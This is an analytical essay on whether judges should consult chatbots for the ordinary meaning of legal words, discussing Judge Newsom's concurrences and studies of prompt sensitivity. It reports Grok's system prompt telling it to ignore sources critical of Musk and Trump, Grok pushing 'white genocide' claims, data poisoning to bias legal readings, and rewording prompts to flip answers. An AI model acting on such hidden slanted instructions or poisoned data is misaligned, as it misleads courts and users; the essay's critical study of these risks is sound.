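# Justin Curl's argument that judges should not use large language models to find ordinary meaning

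## Ordinary meaning and Judge Newsom's proposal to consult chatbots

American judges often have to decide what an everyday word in a statute or contract covers, and since 2024 a few have asked a chatbot. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that they should not. The article appeared on May 22, 2025 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Its authors are Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard; Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton; Kart Kandula, a Princeton doctoral student in computer science with a law degree from Yale; and Faiz Surani, a data scientist at Stanford's RegLab. They say that a chatbot's answers reflect the choices of the company that built it, and so cannot serve as neutral evidence of how people use words. They do not object to judges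 using the same tools to gather historical sources or help with drafting. They planned a longer law review article, but as of June 2026 Curl's list of publications included only the Lawfare piece on this subject.

The ordinary meaning of a word or phrase in a legal text is what it would have conveyed to ordinary speakers of the language when the text was adopted. It matters most to textualists, who hold that judges should apply the meaning of a text's words and leave aside the purposes or intentions behind them. Textualists need evidence of usage that is independent of the judge's own sense of the right outcome, and they usually look in a dictionary, because someone else wrote it, typically before the dispute began, and both sides can check it. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) notes that dictionaries became ubiquitous in legal interpretation with the rise of modern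 textualism, as did linguistic canons, which are rules of thumb about legal language, such as the presumption that no word in a statute is redundant. It also notes a long-standing doubt about whether judges who cite these tools are looking for ordinary meaning or justifying a result they already prefer. Some scholars instead favor corpus linguistics, which studies usage by searching and counting real examples in a documented collection of texts.

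A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built on an LLM, and a prompt is the question or instruction a user gives it. The idea of using LLMs as evidence of ordinary meaning is prominent largely because of Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Newsom, a committed textualist, set out the idea in two concurrences in 2024. A concurrence is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's result, and it does not bind later courts.

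### The trampoline in *Snell*

The first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, began with a backyard trampoline in Alabama. According to Judge Branch (2024), in the court's opinion of May 28, a family hired James Snell, who ran a landscaping business, to make an above-ground trampoline level with the lawn. The job included planting and irrigation, but Snell also dug and drained a pit, built retaining walls of concrete block, finished them with a wooden cap and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and, according to her father's lawsuit, struck her face on the wood. The father eventually added Snell as a defendant.

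Snell asked his insurer to defend him, and it refused. The relevant part of his policy covered only injuries arising from one listed operation, "Insured performs landscaping," and the policy did not define landscaping. The trial court held that the ordinary meaning of the word did not include installing a trampoline. The two sides continued to dispute the word's meaning on appeal.

Newsom, who sat on the appeal panel, writes in his concurrence that he spent hours on the word "landscaping." He started with dictionaries. Webster's definition involved altering the plant cover, Oxford's involved changing contours and adding ornamental features, and Snell's brief included broader definitions from Dictionary.com and Wikipedia. Newsom could not derive a single test from them. If landscaping had to be natural, walkways and accent lights would not count, which seemed wrong to him. If it had to be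 decorative, regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement would not count, but he had once done that and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work did not look much like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why and did not trust a gut reaction.

Newsom then wondered aloud, half as a joke, how ChatGPT would answer, and a clerk typed in: "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The reply defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave examples that included paths, fences and water features. This matched Newsom's own sense that landscaping isn't limited to plants or decoration. He was wary of accepting the answer because he liked it, so he tried a second question: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that it is, because a trampoline changes the look and function of the space.

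Newsom then tried both questions on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard's general definition resembled ChatGPT's and included retaining walls among its examples. Its answer about the trampoline was that a broad definition would include the work, a narrow one limited to vegetation would not, and the choice was "a matter of opinion." Newsom took the two chatbots' answers to indicate that Snell's work "just might be landscaping." That is a generous reading of Bard's answer, which restated the problem he had started with.

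Newsom does not mention that both chatbots' definitions resemble the Wikipedia definition that Snell's lawyers had already quoted in their brief. All three center on changing the "visible features" of "an area of land." Newsom hoped that the chatbots' answers distilled a vast number of everyday uses. They may have, or they may have more or less repeated an encyclopedia, and a judge cannot tell which from the text of the answers.

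None of this affected the outcome. Snell's insurance application had asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection," and he had checked "No." The Alabama Supreme Court treats an insurance application as part of the policy, so the Eleventh Circuit panel ruled against Snell even though it assumed that "landscaping" was ambiguous and read it in his favor. ChatGPT's "yes" had also favored him. Newsom joined the panel's opinion in full.

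### Newsom's reasons and his reservations

By the end of the exercise, Newsom had moved from thinking the idea ludicrous to what he called a "pretty firm 'maybe.'" He considered the training data the best of his five reasons. The ordinary-meaning rule rests on how ordinary people talk, and LLMs are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written. He cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, and he understood the sources to range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. "Landscaping" would appear there in advertisements, do-it-yourself sites, government records and casual chatter, and he saw little reason to suspect that the writers had chosen their words to skew the data. He therefore expected a model to give useful statistical predictions of how people use the word. Curl and colleagues quote that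 expectation and reject it, because companies change a model considerably between its initial training on all that text and its release as a chatbot.

His second reason is context. A dictionary lists both the bat that flies and the bat that hits baseballs, and the reader has to choose between them. A language model also processes the surrounding words, so its output can reflect the right sense. His third reason is access. His queries cost nothing and any citizen could run them, whereas the online Oxford English Dictionary is behind a paywall.

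The fourth reason, transparency, is more surprising, since Newsom admits that he does not know exactly what data the companies use. He is comparing chatbots with current practice, in which dictionary editors make judgments that few readers examine, and judges who consult several dictionaries seldom explain why they quoted one definition and not the others. Newsom printed his prompts and the answers in an appendix and recommends that others do the same. His criticism of judges is fair, and this disclosure is better than none, but a reader of the appendix still cannot find out why the chatbots gave those answers. Newsom partly concedes this when he calls it "next to impossible" to trace an answer to particular training data.

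Finally, he prefers LLMs to other empirical methods. He considers surveys of ordinary people "wildly impractical" for a working court. He also repeats the criticism that corpus linguistics gives whoever compiles the collection too much discretion over what goes in, and he doubts that LLMs carry the same risk. This is the weakest of his five reasons, because AI companies also select and refine their models' training data, as Newsom's own footnotes acknowledge, and an opponent can at least check the selection in a documented corpus.

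He weighs four drawbacks and finds none of them fatal:

| Drawback | Newsom's answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs "hallucinate," producing false statements such as citations to cases that do not exist | The technology is improving, the danger is smaller for general questions about meaning, and lawyers mislead courts too |
| Training data miss offline speech, and with it the usage of poorer, rural and minority communities | Much offline material ends up online, and dictionaries have a similar gap |
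| Lawyers, judges or litigants might manipulate the models or shop around for a good answer | People already shop among dictionaries; disclosing prompts and querying several models would help, even against a company that tilted its own product |
| Courts might slide toward "robo judges" | No judge should apply a chatbot's definition mechanically |

He gives an example of a related problem, regional usage. In parts of the South and Midlands, a "toboggan" is a knitted cap, but when Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it gave only the sled. This is a realistic concern for a court that sits in the South. He advised adding the context to the prompt, which works for an interpreter who already knows that the second meaning exists.

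Newsom proposes only that LLMs be "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit," a source of extra data points beside dictionaries, canons and the grammar of the text. He advises judges to try differently worded prompts, report the range of results, and perhaps ask the same question many times and count the answers. He also sees a difficulty with older texts. Snell's policy dated from 2017, but courts regularly need to know what a word meant in 1787 or 1868, and he hopes engineers will find a way to limit a query to a period.

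Newsom also changed his mind about his second question and thought that only the general one, about the meaning of "landscaping," was appropriate. Models, like dictionaries, are best used to help show how people use a word, and applying that meaning to a particular trampoline is a different task. The change is sensible and leaves the decision to the judge. But without the trampoline question, Newsom has only two more broad definitions of landscaping, and his original problem was that he had several of those and no way to get from them to an answer.

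### The cashier in *Deleon*

Judge Newsom returned to the subject a little over three months later, in *United States v. Deleon*. Judge Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court on September 5, describes a robbery that took about a minute. Joseph Deleon asked a convenience-store cashier for cigarettes, handed over $10 and, when the register opened, pulled out a handgun. The cashier gave him all the cash and then $40 in postage stamps. A counter separated the two men throughout, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier.

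The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges use to calculate prison terms, raise the offense level for robbery by two if anyone was "physically restrained" to facilitate the crime or the escape. The trial judge applied the increase, which raised Deleon's level from 20 to 22, finding that the gun had kept the cashier where he stood. Deleon objected that practically every armed robbery would qualify on this reading.

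The Eleventh Circuit's earlier decisions were against him. They applied the increase whenever a robber left victims "no alternative but compliance," and a three-judge panel has to follow earlier panels until the Supreme Court or the full circuit court overrules them. So the panel affirmed the sentence, although none of its members thought the precedents were right. Rosenbaum wrote a separate concurrence, joined by Judge Abudu, saying that the plain text requires a restraint on the body. She counted at least five other federal appeals courts that read the phrase more narrowly than the Eleventh Circuit. Newsom agreed with her and urged the full court to take up the question.

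Newsom consulted chatbots again because, as far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defines "physically restrained." Rosenbaum had taken the standard approach of looking up "restrain" and "physically" and combining the definitions. Newsom calls this "breaking-and-repiecing" and accepts that it works well enough here. But it does not always work, since combining the dictionary entries for "white" and "noise" produces something like a loud outcry the color of snow. An LLM does not need a dictionary entry for the phrase because it has processed whole sentences. Newsom points out that it can distinguish a teacher who passed out the assignments from a teacher who passed out on the floor.

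This time he kept to the general question. ChatGPT defined the phrase as limiting or preventing someone's movement "by using physical force or some kind of device," and its examples included handcuffs and straps. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave much the same definition, but the wording changed slightly when he repeated the question, so he asked it thirty more times across three chatbots. He concluded that the phrase requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device or instrument, and noted with satisfaction that the dictionary method had produced the same result.

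That agreement offers some reassurance that the chatbots are reliable, but it also means that they added little in this case. Newsom thinks LLMs would be most useful for phrases that mean more than the sum of their words, but he deferred considering those. The definitions also don't refute Deleon's argument as clearly as Newsom suggests. One of Claude's answers includes "confining someone to a limited space," which is close to what the trial judge said the gun had done to the cashier.

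## Company control, training and the judge's duty to decide

Curl and colleagues agree with earlier critics that LLMs have technical flaws and that using a private AI service for court work raises privacy risks. They consider the company's control over the answers a more basic problem. Their argument has three premises:

1. The companies that build LLMs can steer the models' answers, and they do.
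2. Even when nobody means to distort anything, training moves a chatbot's language away from ordinary usage.
3. A judge who relies on a chatbot for the meaning of a word hands part of the decision to the company that built it.

Curl and his coauthors conclude that judges may use LLMs to find historical sources or help with drafting, but should not treat an LLM itself as a source of ordinary meaning.

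### How developers steer a chatbot

Companies do some of their steering of models during training. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and those choices become training data. Anthropic published its list, which drew on sources including the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and principles from other AI labs. One principle favored the answer that most discouraged torture and slavery. Curl and colleagues are concerned that a company chose the principles, though they don't dispute the content.

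Developers can also change a finished chatbot by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model processes before the user's question. In early 2025 users extracted the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and found the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added it without asking and that the company had reversed the change. Grok later began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When users asked why, it answered that it had instructions to accept the claim as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of what they say, but Grok's behavior had clearly changed.

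Filters are cruder because they block certain questions or answers outright. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests or criticism of President Xi Jinping. To look for an American equivalent, Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini model for existing laws that could inspire a statute aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. It refused, but when they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

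The contrast is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. Chatbots often respond differently when asked the same thing again, and Curl and colleagues report no repeated trials. They also present the refusal as an example of filtering, although training can produce the same behavior and an outsider cannot tell which caused it.

The examples show that developers have this kind of control and sometimes use it for political or commercial ends, but none involves a contested legal word. Curl and colleagues instead offer a hypothetical in which xAI trains a model to read statutes and contracts in ways that favor Musk's companies in their many lawsuits, and nobody can detect it. The lack of a known case doesn't support their argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because undetectable distortion would leave no examples to cite.

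### Newsom's reply on manipulation

Newsom had considered tampering a year earlier, in his *Snell* concurrence. He called the corruption of training data "a real concern," perhaps especially because AI companies might themselves be litigants, but he gave several reasons to think that courts could manage it.

Newsom thought it almost inconceivable, given the amount of data involved, that anyone could secretly add enough text to change a model's answers. This was probably too optimistic. *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* (Henderson, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which a handful of altered documents could change how a model interprets a text, and notes that nothing stops a model's creator from using the same technique to favor particular readings of statutes. The article came out less than three weeks before *Snell* and shares an author with the Lawfare piece. *Large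 Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) quotes its warning.

Newsom also relied on training cutoffs. A model learns from text up to a certain date, which for GPT-4 was once September 2021, so a litigant cannot plant documents in its training data after a dispute begins. That is a fair answer to concerns about outsiders, but a cutoff does not restrain the developer, who can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a filter at any time. The line about Musk and Trump, for example, required no tampering with training data.

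He also doubted that a company would think corrupting its own product for an advantage in one case served its long-term interest. This is plausible for a company acting as a whole, but xAI said that a single employee changed Grok without permission, and an employee may not share the company's long-term interests. The stakes can also go beyond one case, since a court's reading of a statute affects everyone the statute covers. AI companies now appear in court often. For instance, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

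Finally, Newsom suggested asking several companies' models. This is his best safeguard, because a definition that one company had distorted would probably differ from the others. But comparing models would not reveal a bias that they all share. They could share one because their developers used much of the same web text and similar training methods, or because the statute in question regulates AI companies, which would all prefer the same reading.

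### What post-training does to language

Newsom's main argument for LLMs was that they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. That is a reasonable description of pre-training, the first stage of training. A developer starts with a neural network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. After trillions of examples, the weights reflect a great deal about which words people use together.

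After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not yet work as a chatbot. Curl and colleagues explain that if a user typed "What is landscaping?", the model might continue with "What is hiking? What is baseball? What is agriculture?" because its training text contains many lists of questions. Or it might imitate an internet commenter and insult the user for not knowing. Waldon and colleagues tested real models by asking for a haiku about Georgetown University's football team. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one, but davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had only been pre-trained, continued the request as if it were part of a contest announcement, adding that winners would get a free pass to the next game.

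Post-training turns such a model into one that answers questions. The developer usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests paired with suitable responses. In the next step, preference alignment, people or other models rate possible answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The finished product also has a hidden system prompt, a procedure for picking each token from the probabilities, and often a filter. The system that answered Newsom's question about landscaping included all of this, but he described only the first part.

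Waldon and colleagues, who include linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, examined some of the post-training data that companies have made public. In one collection from the chipmaker Nvidia, raters scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these scales measures whether an answer reflects ordinary usage. One entry asked for words that rhyme with "flung," and the model offered "ring," "wing," "king" and "stung." The raters gave this answer 3 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. Curl and colleagues partly blame foreign workers for unrepresentative data, but Nvidia hired raters in the United States and screened them for English proficiency. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that a few bad entries do not show how commercial chatbots perform. The largest companies keep their own data private.

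Waldon and colleagues also argue that, even if the training data were perfect, a chatbot's answer to a question about language would not be a summary of the usage in that data. They cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models generally assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence such as "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied." But when the researchers asked the models directly whether a sentence was good English, the answer could contradict those probabilities. So a model might assign a low probability to "landscaping" as a word for installing recreational equipment and still answer yes to Newsom's question about the trampoline. A chatbot may be imitating online dictionaries and language forums, which are also in its training text.

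Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, made a similar criticism in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). He called it a "mistaken assumption" that ChatGPT or Claude is "a lookup engine for American English." His description of the error is apt, though he is not an independent source, because Surani works at his lab and he has written with Henderson.

### The word "delve"

The best-known sign of post-training is ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve," which is Curl and colleagues' main example. They explain it by saying that much of ChatGPT's post-training data came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where "delve" is much more common in business and formal English. They present this as fact, but the published research does not support it.

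Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate," that had suddenly become more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety, and say this initial check does not support the Nigerian explanation. The check is limited because most of the collections contain only about a million words.

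The same study does suggest that post-training is involved. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with pre-training only and one that Meta had also tuned for chat. They measured how well each version predicted human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The pre-trained version scored 1.616 on the human text and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, so it predicted the human text slightly better. The chat version scored 1.051 on the human text and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so it predicted ChatGPT's better. Juzek and Ward caution that features other than the 21 words might explain the difference.

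Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gives more direct evidence. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The version with post-training used "underscore" as a verb about 125 times per million words, compared with about 4 for the version without it. They also recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, as stand-ins for the raters technology companies often hire. Participants saw pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the overused words they contained, and chose one from each pair. After the researchers removed careless responses, participants had chosen the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward hypothesize that training on a great many ratings can turn this slight preference into a conspicuous habit.

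This supports the claim that human ratings change a model's vocabulary, but not the claim about Nigerian and Kenyan English, because the study included no American raters for comparison and deliberately excluded abstracts containing "delve."

A chatbot that overuses "delve" may still define it correctly, and judges want definitions. Curl and colleagues offer no evidence that post-training makes definitions worse. Waldon and colleagues did not measure this either, but they cite a comparison by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who found that the effect of post-training on judgments of ordinary meaning depends on the question and the model family. His finding undermines Newsom's assumption that a chatbot simply passes on the usage in its pre-training text, but it does not show that post-training consistently moves models away from ordinary meaning.

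### Clerks, dictionaries and corpora

The legal system gives judges the job of deciding what the law is. Curl and colleagues' remaining premise is that a judge who outsources a key part of that decision is not doing the job. Judges already get a lot of help, which is a difficulty for this premise.

Law clerks do research and draft opinions, and few people think that a judge who uses them has abdicated the duty to decide. Curl and colleagues reply that judges vet, hire and employ their clerks, while a company controls a commercial LLM and can monitor or alter it at any time. They think most judges would be displeased to find a clerk taking instructions from OpenAI, even if the clerk had shown no bias toward the company. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to treat a chatbot as a trusted assistant. It is less effective against Newsom, who wanted to use chatbots more like dictionaries,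 because judges do not vet the people who write dictionaries either.

If private control disqualified a source, judges would have to give up dictionaries too, because dictionary publishers are private and their editors make choices. Newsom describes how Merriam-Webster's editors spend a couple of hours a day reading published material and marking new words and usages, which go into a database of more than 70 million words. A "definer" then decides what the entry should say. Newsom also recalls a warning from Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner that two editors may have thrown a dictionary together quickly and cheaply.

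Curl and colleagues try to distinguish LLMs from dictionaries by the kind of answer each gives. A dictionary defines a word without reference to the case. An LLM can use the context to produce an answer about whether the word applies, so they expect judges to defer to it more. This argument works well against Newsom's question about the trampoline, which he came to regret, but less well against his general question about landscaping, because the reply looked much like a dictionary entry.

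A better distinction, which they do not draw, is that a printed dictionary stays the same after the lawsuit begins. Both parties can consult the same page, and so can an appeals court years later. Waldon and colleagues explain that commercial chatbots change constantly and often without notice, so even a judge who records the date and the model's name cannot ensure that the opposing lawyer, or anyone else, will be able to query the same system again.

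Corpus linguistics takes time, money and some technical skill to do properly, whereas a judge can get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds. Curl and colleagues consider this ease a danger because it tempts judges to defer to the model. They offer no evidence about how judges behave, though Waldon and colleagues cite older research on automation, which found that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution. Still, ease of use is a weak objection on its own, since dictionaries are easy to use too.

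A court could avoid many of these problems by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot secretly alter the court's downloaded copy, and if it released the model before the dispute arose, it is unlikely to have tailored the model to the case. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models for this reason. They also recommend recording the exact version, the prompt and the settings that govern randomness, so that both sides can reproduce the answers. Curl and colleagues carefully limit their warning about undue influence to "commercial LLMs," but they do not discuss open models, an option that considerably weakens their argument.

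An open-weight model still has the effects of its developer's post-training, and the developer may not have published the training data. Two nonprofit developers, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, have released models along with their training data, so outsiders can inspect it. The case against using such a model rests mainly on whether its answers are accurate, and less on who controls it. In 2024, Henderson and colleagues warned that claims about meaning can depend heavily on the choice of model. They proposed that courts screen such evidence more carefully and let opponents test it, an approach that suits this situation better than a general prohibition.

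### What the judge still decides

Curl and colleagues say that judges who use LLMs shift discretion to the people who design the models rather than reduce it. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, agree that developers gain influence, but also show that much discretion stays with the judge, because someone has to choose the model, word the prompt and decide how much of the case to describe. They expect "LLM-shopping" to replace dictionary-shopping, with judges settling on whichever answer suits them.

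Choosing the context is the hardest of these tasks to hand over. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of" sex protected gay and transgender employees. Both sides reasoned as textualists. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, applied the words even though the legislators might not have anticipated the result. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought it mattered what Americans in 1964 would have understood the law to cover. An LLM could answer a prompt based on either approach, but the judge would first have to choose between them, and the justices disagreed mainly about that choice.

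If all judges agreed to use one model and one prompt, their own preferences would have less influence, and Pruss and Allen concede that the results might become more consistent. But the developers' choices would affect every case, and few people in the courtroom would notice them. The warning about company control is most persuasive in this situation. A judge who can choose among many models and prompts has not really handed the decision to any one company, although she may have disguised her own part in it. A court system that standardized on one commercial product would come much closer to handing it over.

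Pruss and Allen also make an argument about the duty to decide that does not depend on companies. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to settle a question of ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Pruss and Allen imagine a judge who lets such a poll, or an LLM that predicts its result perfectly, determine the outcome. This would remove her personal bias, as a coin flip would, but she would still have failed to decide the case herself, as the Constitution requires.

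They are right about that judge, but Newsom asked only for extra evidence and does not propose to act like her. Pruss and Allen also dislike the use of LLMs as evidence, but the only use they prohibit absolutely is letting an LLM decide the final question, such as whether a parent with a stroller has broken a rule against vehicles in the park. They expect judges to ask LLMs what "vehicle" means, and want them to treat the answer as flawed evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary. Consulting an LLM as evidence is different from letting it decide the case, and Curl and colleagues move too quickly from one to the other. They would need to show that judges defer to chatbots in practice.

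### The uses they allow

The uses that Curl and colleagues permit are harder to separate from the forbidden one than they suggest. They praise OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches for material and compiles reports, as an excellent aid for gathering historical sources. A judge can form her own view of a source that the tool finds, which she cannot do with a bare statement of what a word means. But she cannot assess sources that the tool leaves out, and a company could influence which ones those are. Their clearest example of company control is an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore certain sources.

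Waldon and colleagues make a similar distinction and give a clearer reason for it. They advise judges not to ask a chatbot what a legal text means, but would let them use one to look for arguments they had overlooked. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on its source, and a judge can check it against dictionaries, corpora and the text itself, whereas a chatbot's report of how people ordinarily use a word is only as reliable as the process that produced it.

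## Stability and agreement with human readers

Curl and colleagues' Lawfare article does not test whether chatbots report ordinary usage reliably or give stable answers, and it leaves most technical objections to other critics. Those objections still matter to the argument, because an unreliable source is a poor guide to ordinary meaning even if no company has interfered with it.

A model can be unreliable in several ways. It may answer differently when someone repeats the same prompt (sampling variation) or rewords or reformats it (prompt sensitivity). It may disagree with other models. It may also disagree with ordinary readers, even if it gives the same answer every time to every version of the question. Disagreement with readers matters most to a textualist, but it is also the hardest to measure because someone has to survey the readers.

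### Newsom's thirty queries

In *Deleon*, Newsom checked for sampling variation by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" in ten new chats each. The wording of the thirty answers varied, but he found a common idea in them, that restraint requires tangible force.

Newsom had two explanations for the variation. The first was that a chatbot picks its words partly at random, and its settings control how much randomness there is. The second was that real speakers vary too. Ten people asked to define a phrase would not all use the same words, so he thought some variation might make the models more like ordinary speakers.

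The technical explanation is right, but the comparison with real speakers is doubtful. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) quote a reply by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who compare repeated queries to asking one person the same question many times. The answers show how much that person wavers, not how much people differ from one another. There is also some evidence that models vary less than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with human participants on 25 questions about what is reasonable in legally relevant situations. The models' answers were broadly in line with the human ones but more uniform. The questions concerned reasonableness, not the meaning of words, but in either case a judge could mistake the spread of a chatbot's answers for the spread of public opinion.

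Ten chats per model is also a small sample. If a model gives a particular minority reading 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent chats all miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With thirty chats the chance falls to about 4%, but only if all three models give the reading equally often. Ten matching answers are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the model giving a different reading about a quarter of the time. A court looking for the most common meaning might not care about a rare alternative, but it should not treat ten matching answers as near-certainty.

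A larger sample would not have helped with prompt sensitivity, because if the wording of a question pushes a model toward one answer, it will do so each time the question is repeated. In *Snell*, Newsom had recommended trying different wordings, but his thirty queries in *Deleon* all used the same one.

### Rewording the question

Waldon and colleagues took the questions from Newsom's two cases and made small edits until the chatbots gave contrary answers. This shows that a litigant who wants a particular answer can probably get it by rewording the question. Because the researchers were looking for edits that worked, their results don't measure how often an innocent change of wording would matter.

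Jonathan Choi tested the effect of wording on a larger scale by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. He found considerable prompt sensitivity across models and training methods. But machine-written paraphrases sometimes change the meaning of a question slightly, in which case a different answer is not an error.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, which an earlier team had based on real policies. In one, a man's policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)," and a minor accident damages the GPS navigation system in his car. In the prompt, the researchers ask whether the policy covers the loss, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory."

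The researchers kept the policy and the facts the same and asked the question in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes," asked whether the policy did *not* cover the loss, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered two lettered options in either order. They tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible first words of its reply instead of sampling an answer, so the differences reflect the wording of the question rather than random word choice.

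The 15 models and 138 scenarios make 2,070 combinations, and the model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in fewer than ten of them. Purushothama and colleagues asked a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion weights whether it agreed that the policy covered the loss, and then whether it agreed that the policy did not. The share of scenarios in which it favored coverage shifted by 44 percentage points in the version with pre-training only and by 46 points in the version that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. Three of the smaller models, which the researchers compare to stopped clocks, gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

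Agreement across all nine wordings is a strict test, however. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that the policy does not cover the loss, a question the researchers acknowledge is hard for people too. The human participants in the earlier study answered only one form of the question, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been across wordings. Awkward wordings also caused much of the inconsistency. By the researchers' counts, the plain yes-or-no question produced an answer at odds with the model's majority view in about 9% of combinations, compared with about 61% for the question that asked whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

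When the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five still produced unanimous answers only 33% of the time. That is better than the headline result suggests, but not good enough to dismiss the problem. A judge is unlikely to use a double negative by accident, but lawyers choose their wording to win, and they can try many versions in private before showing one to the court.

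### Rerunning published interpretations

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein instead reran interpretations that supporters of LLMs had published. Most came from *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that Newsom cited in both his concurrences. The critics chose it because they considered its methods the most careful available.

One example was a Florida divorce, *Famiglio v. Famiglio*. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities behind its answer. The model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

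OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test on the replacement that the company recommended, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second." The result also depended on how the model began its sentence, even between phrases that would mean the same thing to a reader. When the model was completing "the ___ filing," "first" was twice as likely as "second," but when it was completing "the date of the ___ filing," "second" was five times as likely as "first."

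Turning the question into multiple choice made matters worse. Versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 mostly picked option A, whichever date it stood for. This is a reason for caution about Newsom's suggestion that judges compare several companies' models, because two companies' models agreed here for a reason unrelated to the contract. The GPT-4 models were less sensitive to the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names, Mark and Jennie, changed how often these models gave a straight answer, from about one time in five to one in two.

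The critics also repeated Newsom's two questions from *Snell* on GPT-3.5, and this time the chatbot answered that installing an in-ground trampoline is not typically landscaping. They traced the difference to small variations in its first answer, the general definition. If that definition ended its list of examples with "other features," the model was three times more likely to include the trampoline than to exclude it. If the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning," the model tended to exclude it. The "yes" that Newsom printed in his appendix was therefore partly luck. Because the definitions were much alike, the result also supports his later decision to ask only for a general definition.

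Grimmelmann and colleagues' last example concerned a technique that Newsom did not use. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether "flood" in an insurance policy included floods with human causes. An LLM represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Arbel and Hoffman used these lists to measure how close the policy's wording was to various natural and human causes of flooding. The two kinds of cause were mixed together in the results, which they took as support for reading "flood" to include both. Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the data and the models but varied the reference point for the measurements and the method of putting them on a common scale. One alternative weakened the original finding, another failed Arbel and Hoffman's own check on unrelated words, and both changes together reversed the finding. Grimmelmann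 and colleagues object that a judge would have no principled way to choose between the methods, though they don't accuse Arbel and Hoffman of choosing unreasonably.

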